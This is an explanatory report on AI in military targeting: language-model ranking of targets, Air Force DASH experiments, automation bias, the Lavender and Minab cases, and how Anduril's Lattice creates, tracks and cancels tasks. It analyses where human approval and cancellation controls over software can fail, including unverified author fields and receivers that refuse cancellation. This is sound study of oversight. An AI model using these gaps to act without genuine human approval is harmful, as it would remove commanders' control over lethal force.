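Language models can work with both the numbers that scoring formulas need and the words in which commanders usually give their guidance. According to CSIS, former Maven technology chief Sean Batir told Katrina Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action, which are plans that set out who does what and when. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed plans and advanced parts of one from the same screen. The scenario was illustrative and showed features that Palantir still planned to build.

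By the war with Iran, the models were part of targeting. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use MSS with Anthropic's model Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.)

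"Strategic importance" plays the same role as the value V in the assignment formula. A commander who sees a 6 next to a target can ask who chose it and what would happen if it were 2. A language model may instead give a persuasive paragraph, and its ranking may change if the user words the request differently. The paragraph may include reasons that a single number can't express, such as a radar's role in protecting a nearby airfield, but it's harder to check whether the model applied the same reasons to every target.

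Unlike an assistant, Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026, doesn't need an officer to ask it a question. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported that its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders. The Pentagon promised options "within seconds" and stated that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Palantir and Lumbra are among the main contractors.

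The Pentagon's statement is about the final selection, which is made from options the agents have already chosen to present. "Within seconds" appears to have been a design goal at launch, since testing and operational evaluation were still to come.

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, doubts that language models can do such work reliably. In July 2025 he argued that a model does only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so if a task needs more computation than the answer allows, the answer is a guess. Assigning twenty weapons to twenty targets could well be such a task. But the argument applies to a model working alone. An agent can pass the numbers to an ordinary optimization program and report the result. The quality of the assignment would then depend more on whether the agent had listed the right targets and given them sensible values.

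It may be hard to track how well the software performs in use. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program told Washington Technology that many offices are starting to use agents and that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge.

### The Air Force's experiments

The most detailed public figures on AI recommendations come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for one step of battle management and test them with serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Six companies and one Air Force team took part in each of the second and third sprints. A later event, MASH, combined the steps.

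| Event | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Find which actions are possible against a target | No time published | About seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full plans | About 19 minutes, 48 percent valid | Under a minute, 97 percent valid for the best tool |
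| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in about the same time |

Nearly all these figures come from the program's own officers or from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing.

DASH 2 tested weapon matching. For each task, the software produced a ranked list of weapons in the area, often with reasons for the ranking, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The lists included Army missile-defense batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane for a job that a satellite might do without putting a crew at risk. Software may help more by adding good options that people overlook than by ranking familiar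 ones faster.

The experiment also showed that the basic assignment formula leaves out a lot. Captain Steven Mohan explained that a difficult task may require one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Any of these may be useless without the others, so the software has to rank whole packages.

Officials have described the gain in speed at DASH 2 very differently. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude gave the counts in the table, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted into a 400-fold difference in plans per second. The time for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. The 400-fold and 120-fold figures are consistent because the software produced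 more plans in each set. Ohlund's figure must measure something else, perhaps the whole task with a person involved.

Henley says in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No crew can read 300 solutions for each problem, so which ones it considers depends on how the software orders them. Ohlund said that the tools could rank their solutions by the commander's intent.

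About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 300 plans would include 90 bad ones. If an officer read only the top three, and the ranking didn't place bad plans lower, the chance that at least one was bad would be about two in three. Henley describes the software as about as accurate as people. That is impressive after two weeks of development, but errors that are equally frequent may not be equally serious. Claude said that the software's mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* described some of the options as "nonsensical". Nonsensical plans are safer than subtle mistakes because someone will notice them.

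Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes to write plans, and the Air Force judged 48 percent of those plans viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. Ohlund put the time saved at "up to 90%", but cutting 19 minutes to under one would save about 95 percent, so at least one of these figures is rough.

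The comparison favored the software in several ways, most of which Ohlund himself explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had designed the problems to take the crews outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including spreadsheets listing each weapon's chance of defeating each target. Unlike the best tools, people under pressure forgot or misremembered what they had read.

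The 97 percent tool also had help from its developers, who put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The score therefore partly reflects their preparation, and a crew with equally tidy tables might have done better than 48 percent. Choosing the best of seven tools after the event also raises the software's figure, just as the best of seven crews would beat the average crew. Henley gives no scores for the other six tools and does not say how many plans the Air Force judged.

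The test was fair in some respects, since the software had no more experience of these problems than the crews did, and CJADC2 is supposed to handle mixed problems from several services. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat tired people on an unfamiliar problem when the numbers are supplied. It is much weaker evidence about an experienced crew on a familiar mission, or about a war in which nobody can look up the true kill probabilities. Organizers added weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out.

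MASH connected three of the steps in May 2026. According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool proposed what to do about a target, a second ranked the capabilities that could do it, and a third added the support each option needed, such as extra aircraft. The tools came from different companies, and a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Chaining tools this way can compound their errors. If each of the three steps were right 90 percent of the time and nobody corrected anything between steps, the final plan would be right about 73 percent of the time.

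The speed figure for MASH comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier. By then the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results. He also noted that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack. The software can still include one in what he called a "menu of decisions" for the commander who has that authority.

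The next sprint, in July 2026, set more ambiguous problems, in which the rules of engagement could change during play and no option was perfect. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or validity figures for this sprint. Validity would be harder to score there because experts could disagree about which plan was best.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said this work may lead to a human "on the loop", where the computer makes all the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the person makes some final decisions. Under that arrangement, software with only recommend permission would do almost everything up to the order itself, which needs the task permission discussed in a later section.

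### Twenty people and two thousand

The Air Force measured single steps in the targeting process. The best-known figure for the whole process still comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people did work that took more than 2,000 in 2003, roughly a hundredfold difference if taken literally.

The date of this achievement is also uncertain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place it in 2022, while CSIS attributes it to the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. The first experiment with MSS, in August 2020, did not go especially well, so the gain took at least two years of work on the software and on how the corps used it.

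The two headcounts may also cover different things. For the corps, CSIS counts the people "in its targeting cell", but for 2003 it counts staff that the cell "benefitted from". The smaller number seems to leave out the contractors who revised the software and the people who trained its detectors. If they were counted, the reduction in staff would still be large, but probably not hundredfold. The comparison also can't show how much of the reduction came from the recommender rather than from the detectors, the shared map or having everything in one program.

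CSIS also says MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS, but doesn't name the earlier campaign it uses for comparison. The number of strikes on the first day of a planned war also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in place and how many targets the staff prepared in advance.

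If a small cell really can choose targets that fast, other parts of the force will limit how quickly it can strike them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Much of the data that software would need to plan deliveries is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. Air operations have a longer delay, because planning and coordinating aircraft and crews takes 72 hours. A recommender may rank the available aircraft in seconds, but it can mostly choose only from those that planners scheduled three days before.

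## Does a human approval step keep the decision with a person?

Recommendation software can put a launcher at the top of a list, but an officer still has to accept the strike before an order goes out. Pentagon officials point to this approval step when they say people make the final decisions. Sometimes the approval is cursory. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

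A long run of acceptances in the log could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was reading them. Telling which requires knowing how the officer handles bad recommendations. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. An officer who rejects 5 at random will probably let through 9 or 10 of the wrong ones. An officer who rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 5 of the sound ones lets through only 2. Their acceptance rates are 95 and 87 percent, so the rates alone would make the two officers seem similar.

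If an approver would accept a wrong recommendation as readily as a sound one, the recommendation is in effect the decision. A headquarters could measure this by putting deliberately wrong recommendations in the approval queue during exercises. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags to check whether screeners notice them.

### What an approver needs

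Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, on September 16, 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

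The time an approver needs depends on what they have to check. Reading "launcher, 4 minutes to strike" takes a few seconds. Opening the image behind the label, comparing it with last month's and asking who lives next door takes much longer. Mysyshyn said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation before it did harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that shortening decision times makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

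More time helps the approver little if all the evidence on the screen comes from the same mistake, as with the mislabeled water tanker. An independent check needs another source, such as a different sensor, a recent photograph or a person who knows the place. The approver also needs to know how reliable the detector is in that day's conditions. According to the Air Force Times, Maven is about 60 percent accurate, but its accuracy falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. An officer who knows only the first figure will put far too much trust in a detection made in a dust storm.

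Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that statistical AI can fail differently from ordinary software, because a small change in the input may produce a very different output. He urged policymakers to focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He also called for special training for people who work with targeting systems.

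Approvers also need to see the options the software rejected. A list of weapons for striking a launcher compares ways to strike, so it will include waiting another hour or leaving the launcher alone only if a designer adds those options. An officer who sees that a slower drone could watch the launcher first may choose differently from one who sees only the fastest jet. The targets the software left out are harder to show because there may be thousands.

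Finally, an approver must be able to refuse without being punished for it. Maven's first users were able to do so. Kraus writes that when the software reached Somalia in 2017, special operators found it useless and disconnected it, and only later found some of its detections helpful. (This also weakens the comparison of Somali strikes before and after Maven's arrival, since the software was off for part of the later period.) Refusing is harder when a tool has become the standard way to work and superiors count the targets. An officer who rejects a sound target may have to explain why it escaped, while one who accepts a bad target can point to the system's recommendation and the staff's endorsement.

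### One target every 86 seconds

Critics of the war with Iran often cite its pace as evidence that nobody could have reviewed the targets properly. CSIS puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, which is about one every 86 seconds. According to Harper, Stanley gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days for the campaign, which is about one every four minutes.

These averages measure how often strikes happened. They would equal the review time only if one person had approved every target, one after another, on the day of the strike. Many people can review targets in parallel, and they can start weeks before the war. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that US Central Command keeps a list of possible targets in Iran that the military has compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would normally recheck the chosen targets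 in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

The same 1,000 targets are therefore compatible with very different amounts of attention. The staffing in this table is invented.

| How the approvals might have worked | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One commander approves a finished list in an hour-long meeting | 3.6 seconds |
| One person approves every target during the 24 hours | 86 seconds |
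| Twenty people work in parallel for the same 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Twenty people work eight hours a day for the three weeks before | 3 hours 22 minutes |

A headquarters could also combine the first and last rows, with weeks of careful staff work followed by a commander's quick signature. Finding out what happened would require records of when each reviewer opened and closed each file, which the Pentagon has not published.

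The pace still has some value as evidence. If each target needs an hour of one person's attention, a force striking 1,000 targets a day needs about 42 reviewers working at all times, and a force striking 100 needs about 4. A headquarters that speeds up its strikes without adding reviewers or preparing more targets in advance has to give each target less attention. The list of prepared targets will also shrink as a war goes on, so the later days could have been harder on reviewers than the first, even though the average interval was longer.

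Klare reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in Iran, after news organizations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. Supporting that charge would take evidence about particular strikes, or about how people respond to advice from a machine, because the strike rate alone isn't enough.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error among 80 students doing a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid missed about 3 percent of the events they were supposed to catch. Students with a reliable but imperfect aid missed about 41 percent of the events that it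 failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Horowitz and Kahn studied a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer trust AI advice too readily, at least for a while. Reliance also depended on the task's difficulty and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

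Participants in that study were members of the public, and misidentifying an aircraft harmed no one. Doctors are a better comparison in some ways, since they are trained, decide under uncertainty and answer for the result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

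Language models give reasons with their answers, which might help a reader catch a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases and a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. After statistical adjustment, that group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than those of the group with error-free advice. All the doctors had completed at least 20 hours of AI training and were free to ignore the model.

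Across many clinical studies, the average effect is smaller. In the systematic review *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt calculated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. If doctors working alone would make the wrong decision in 20 of 100 cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

It isn't clear which of these figures best predicts what an officer would do. Officers train together on a particular system and have rules that require certain checks, which should reduce the bias. But they also work tired and under threat, against enemies who are trying to fool the sensors. The frequency of errors matters too. In Qazi's experiment, half the cases contained a planted error, so an alert doctor had several chances to become suspicious. Users of a targeting tool that is right 98 times out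 of 100 may be much less alert. The tool would then be safer overall, but the approval step would catch a smaller share of its errors.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Automation bias led to the deaths of allied aircrew before anyone connected language models to targeting software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries, which fire at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly planes and killed three airmen.

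On March 23, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. Their training had focused on recognizing threats in general and spent too little time on spotting false alarms, and much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A person approved the launch, but had little time and almost no information apart from the software's classification.

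The second case was worse as an example of control. On April 2, a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers brought to readiness. The system was in its automatic mode, so this was enough for it to fire. The officer's order prepared the launchers for a shot that somebody would still have to approve, or so the officer thought. (The next section explains how such settings work.)

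In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered real targets by more than 4,000 to 1. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

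The Patriot classified targets using conventional rules rather than machine learning, but its crews would have had the same difficulty with a neural network. They had to overrule a machine within a minute, even though they had learned that it was usually right.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of token review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli military used a machine-learning system of that name to score Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The system reportedly marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human".

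According to these officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups don't have women in their ranks. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defense worker or a man who shared a militant's name, and Abraham's sources said the system sometimes flagged such men. They also said the army approved wider use of the system after an early manual check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate. On a list of 37,000, a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the military did not attack everyone on the list.

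The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024. The military said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

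Part of the dispute is about what to call the software. Both statements about review could be true, because a directive can require an independent examination that tired officers complete in 20 seconds. Six consistent accounts are serious evidence of what happened in some units, but they can't show how common it was. Logs could settle the matter, but the Israeli military hasn't released any.

A shortage of staff time would not fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary work. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, which 40 analysts could finish in about a month. That is a substantial commitment in wartime, but an army could make it if it wanted to. Abraham's sources described pressure from superiors to produce more targets and said commanders treated the machine's accuracy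 as settled.

Israel's Gospel, a different system, reviews intelligence and recommends targets. Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), cites an estimate that it does so at least 50 times faster than human analysts. If the same number of reviewers have to clear everything the software suggests, each suggestion gets one fiftieth of the attention. Ropelewski supports the US Army's use of AI but warns that relying too much on its recommendations could weaken officers' initiative.

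### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Teachers had called parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran, and some parents were still on their way. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that between 157 and 168 people died and that Airwars later identified 157 of them by name, including 123 children. Early reports gave higher numbers, such as at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

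The evidence suggests that the United States was responsible, though the government has not publicly accepted this and President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States did it. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica reports that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A US official told reporters that a preliminary military assessment also found the United States at fault, according to a story Michigan Public (2026) carried in March.

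The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. The military's targeting database still showed the site as it was before the change.

A US official told the Associated Press that at least one American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed the targets didn't know. Senators wrote in a July 13 letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, based on press reports, that the analyst's remark went into a digital intelligence tool that had no connection to the authoritative targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database.

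The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew it was out of date. An office created to reduce civilian harm had been updating the list, but the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. They said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. This complicates the earlier account, in which the approvers were misled by bad data through no fault of their own. Two of the three sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted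 standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts asked users to verify old intelligence again and were part of the platform on which staff developed targets.

This fits with the claim that target developers did not know about the school, since a warning that a file is old doesn't show that children are in the building. The warning is a reason for the approver to check again before relying on the file, and a recent satellite photograph might have been enough. If CNN's sources are right, the approval step failed even though the approvers had been warned and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The approvers could have refused or postponed the strike, but they were able to continue without checking because the software only warned them and did not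 block approval.

The published evidence does not show that AI played any part in selecting the school. Central Command declined to say whether it had, citing the investigation. Albergotti reported in March that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from human-made lists, whereas the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. His sources were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of the reporting came later, but nothing published since contradicts him on this point.

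Albergotti also argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, because it could have compared old and new images or found the school with a simple internet search. Reuters had found it in business listings. His claim is plausible if the AI had the right data and an instruction to look for civilian buildings. A language model that could read only the targeting database would have repeated the outdated description, perhaps in a more confidently worded summary. The analyst's note was in a different tool, so connecting that tool to the database would have helped with or without AI.

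The software may be indirectly linked to the strike. A headquarters that can attack 1,000 targets on the first day needs 1,000 targets ready, which makes old database entries attractive. Cohen's sources described a rush for targets, but none of the published accounts attributes it to MSS.

The military has the information to resolve much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April, and the command has kept it. A US official told Cohen that it needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved. Some of Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar errors. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026),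 the Pentagon planned in October to withhold the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

In a July letter on the U.S. Senate website, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens to the target afterwards. The question applies well beyond Minab. Without such a procedure, an analyst's doubt may sit in a notes field while the target moves forward. Analysts may also hesitate to raise doubts. Cohen recounts that General Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after the agency's assessment of an earlier strike on Iran contradicted the president's claims of success. That assessment came after the strike and did not block anything, but other analysts could reasonably draw conclusions from what happened to Kruse.

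### More time to judge, or more targets

Supporters of these tools argue that they strengthen human judgment by removing tedious work. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites no measurement of either. The argument still has a sound basis. If analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, as Cukor said, they had 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift left to think. Software that halved the gathering time would leave them more than five hours, about 17 times as much.

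Whether each target then gets more thought depends on how the headquarters uses the gain. An analyst who handles ten times as many targets as before still has more time for each one, but at twenty times as many has less. By its own comparison, the 18th Airborne Corps used its gain to do the same work with about a hundredth of the staff. That is a reasonable choice for a headquarters that has to stay small to survive, but it leaves fewer people to disagree with a recommendation.

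Human judgment without such tools also has a poor record. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses Minab alongside two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team claimed those 10 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Nobody can test that claim, but during one raid Maven spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

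People also misread correct information from machines. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed it was descending toward the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Unlike in the Tornado case, more deference to the computer would have prevented the deaths.

A related defense is that commanders have never seen the raw evidence. The people behind the 2003 targeting cell discarded nearly everything they collected and sent the commander a short list. The commander who signed it relied on their judgment much as an officer today relies on a ranking. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) gives this some experimental support. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people in total, the last experiment with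 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

The comparison with a human staff is only partly valid. A commander can ask a colonel how sure he is, and over several months will learn when he exaggerates. Members of a large staff also make different mistakes, so one may catch what another has missed. If a hundred headquarters use the same model, all of them may mistake the same kind of water tanker for a launcher on the same day. One advantage of software over the colonel is that it can record every option it rejected and how long the approver looked at each one. A headquarters could use those records to find out whether its approvers were actually making decisions.

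## How does a task permission move a sensor, a vehicle or a weapon?

After an officer accepts a recommendation, someone has to send an order in a form that a machine or crew can receive. A program with task permission can also send it. Anduril publishes the format of Lattice's orders for developers who connect drones, cameras and other equipment to the system, so anyone can trace how an order gets from sender to receiver.

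Suppose a surveillance drone is circling over a northern valley when a radar picks up an unidentified vehicle in a southern valley, 40 kilometers away. A person or a program decides that the drone should go and look.

### Creating the order

In Lattice, the order to the drone is a task. According to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, a task's main fields are a plain-language description of up to 4,096 characters, a specification, an author and an assignee, which here is the drone. The specification holds the instruction in a form that software can read. In this case it might be an "Investigate" task that gives either the vehicle's ID in the shared picture or a latitude, longitude and altitude. Anduril calls any receiver of tasks an "agent", whether or not it contains AI.

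People usually create a task by selecting the drone on the Lattice screen, choosing a job from a menu, filling in the details and pressing "Execute Task". The button calls the function CreateTask, according to an older Anduril guide, *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*. A program can call the same function directly. A headquarters that wants a person to confirm a program's tasks therefore has to add that step elsewhere, for example in the program or in the drone's software.

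A task's author can be a person or a system. In one of Anduril's code examples the author is a service, and in another the program enters an operator's email address. Because the program fills in this field, an operator's name there doesn't prove that the operator decided to send the drone. Anduril's guide doesn't explain whether Lattice checks the name against the credentials the program logged in with (the next section discusses whose credentials an AI agent uses). According to Anduril's reference for the task format, the record of who created a task never changes, but this helps an investigator only if the first entry was right.

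An order to attack uses the same kind of message. The older guide lists 19 types of task. Some only adjust a sensor. GimbalPoint, for example, aims a camera. Transit and Loiter move a vehicle. Two types, Strike and Smack, have fields for the target, the payloads to use, the time of impact, and the direction and angle of approach. ReleasePayload may or may not be an attack, since the payload could be a bomb or a box of medical supplies.

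The Strike format has no field for the officer who approved the attack, the estimate of civilian harm or the reliability of the target's label. A sender could type these into the description, where a crew might read them but a drone's software probably wouldn't. If the task gives the target as an ID, the receiver depends on the shared picture for the target's position. If the fusion software has wrongly merged that target's track, the weapon could go to the wrong truck.

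### What the receiver reports

Lattice routes the task to the drone and marks it as sent. The drone's software then reports each later stage. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* lists these stages in order: received, acknowledged, will comply ("wilco" in radio shorthand), executing, and done, either successfully or not. Neither final status can change later.

The receiver may also reject the task. Anduril advises developers to check that an asset can do a task before starting it. If the drone lacks the fuel to reach the southern valley, its software can reject the task and give a reason.

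The receiver's own software sends these reports, so "executing" on the operator's screen means only that the drone's program has reported that status. In one of Anduril's sample programs, a receiver that doesn't recognize the type of task logs a message, then reports that it is executing the task anyway. This is teaching code, but developers often start from samples. An operator who wants to be sure should check whether the drone is moving south on the map.

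The order can also get lost. Lattice counts a task as delivered without waiting for the drone to acknowledge it, so if the connection drops silently, the drone may miss the task without anyone noticing. To detect a dropped connection, a developer can have Lattice send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and program the drone to reconnect when one fails to arrive. By default, Lattice sends heartbeats every 30 seconds on one type of connection and none on the other. A lost order to stop could have much worse consequences than a lost order to look at a vehicle, which means losing some surveillance time.

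### What cancellation can do

In April 2026, Anduril announced a function for canceling tasks in its Lattice software (*Cancel tasks API*). If Lattice hasn't yet sent the task, the cancellation takes effect at once. If it has, Lattice can only pass the cancellation request to the receiver, which accepts or rejects it.

The sender may have very little time to cancel a task without the receiver's agreement. Anduril's overview of tasks gives the status of a newly created task as "sent", while the newer guide for senders gives it as "created". If Lattice sends the task immediately, nobody will have time to cancel it first.

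If the drone rejects a request to cancel a task, its software leaves the task's status unchanged and reports an error. In Anduril's example, the software refuses every cancellation while the task is active. Refusing can be sensible, because a vehicle partway through a landing may be safer if it finishes. But the company that connected the drone to Lattice writes this rule, perhaps long before the mission, and the officer who wants to stop the drone may not know the rule. A headquarters should find out in advance which of its assets will refuse cancellations.

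An accepted cancellation ends the task, but it does not remove labels the drone has already published or send the drone back to the northern valley, which would take a new order. If the enemy is jamming the link, the cancellation request won't arrive. A cancellation sent after a gun has fired can't change the shell's path, though it can still change the record.

In a preview that Anduril had released by November 2026, an operator can steer an asset in real time with a stream of joystick movements, but only while the asset is executing a task made for manual control. Anduril's *ListenForManualControlFrames* explains that the inputs carry sequence numbers, so the receiver can detect old ones and handle two control sessions at once. The stream closes when the task ends. One task can therefore contain hundreds of movements, which would appear as a single order in a log that lists only tasks.

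### The task catalog

Each asset in Lattice has a task catalog, a list of the types of task it can perform. According to Anduril's older guide, Lattice will not send an asset a task that isn't in its catalog. The menu on the operator's screen also comes from the catalog. If the surveillance drone's catalog lists only "Investigate" and "Visual ID", nobody can use Lattice to send it a Strike task.

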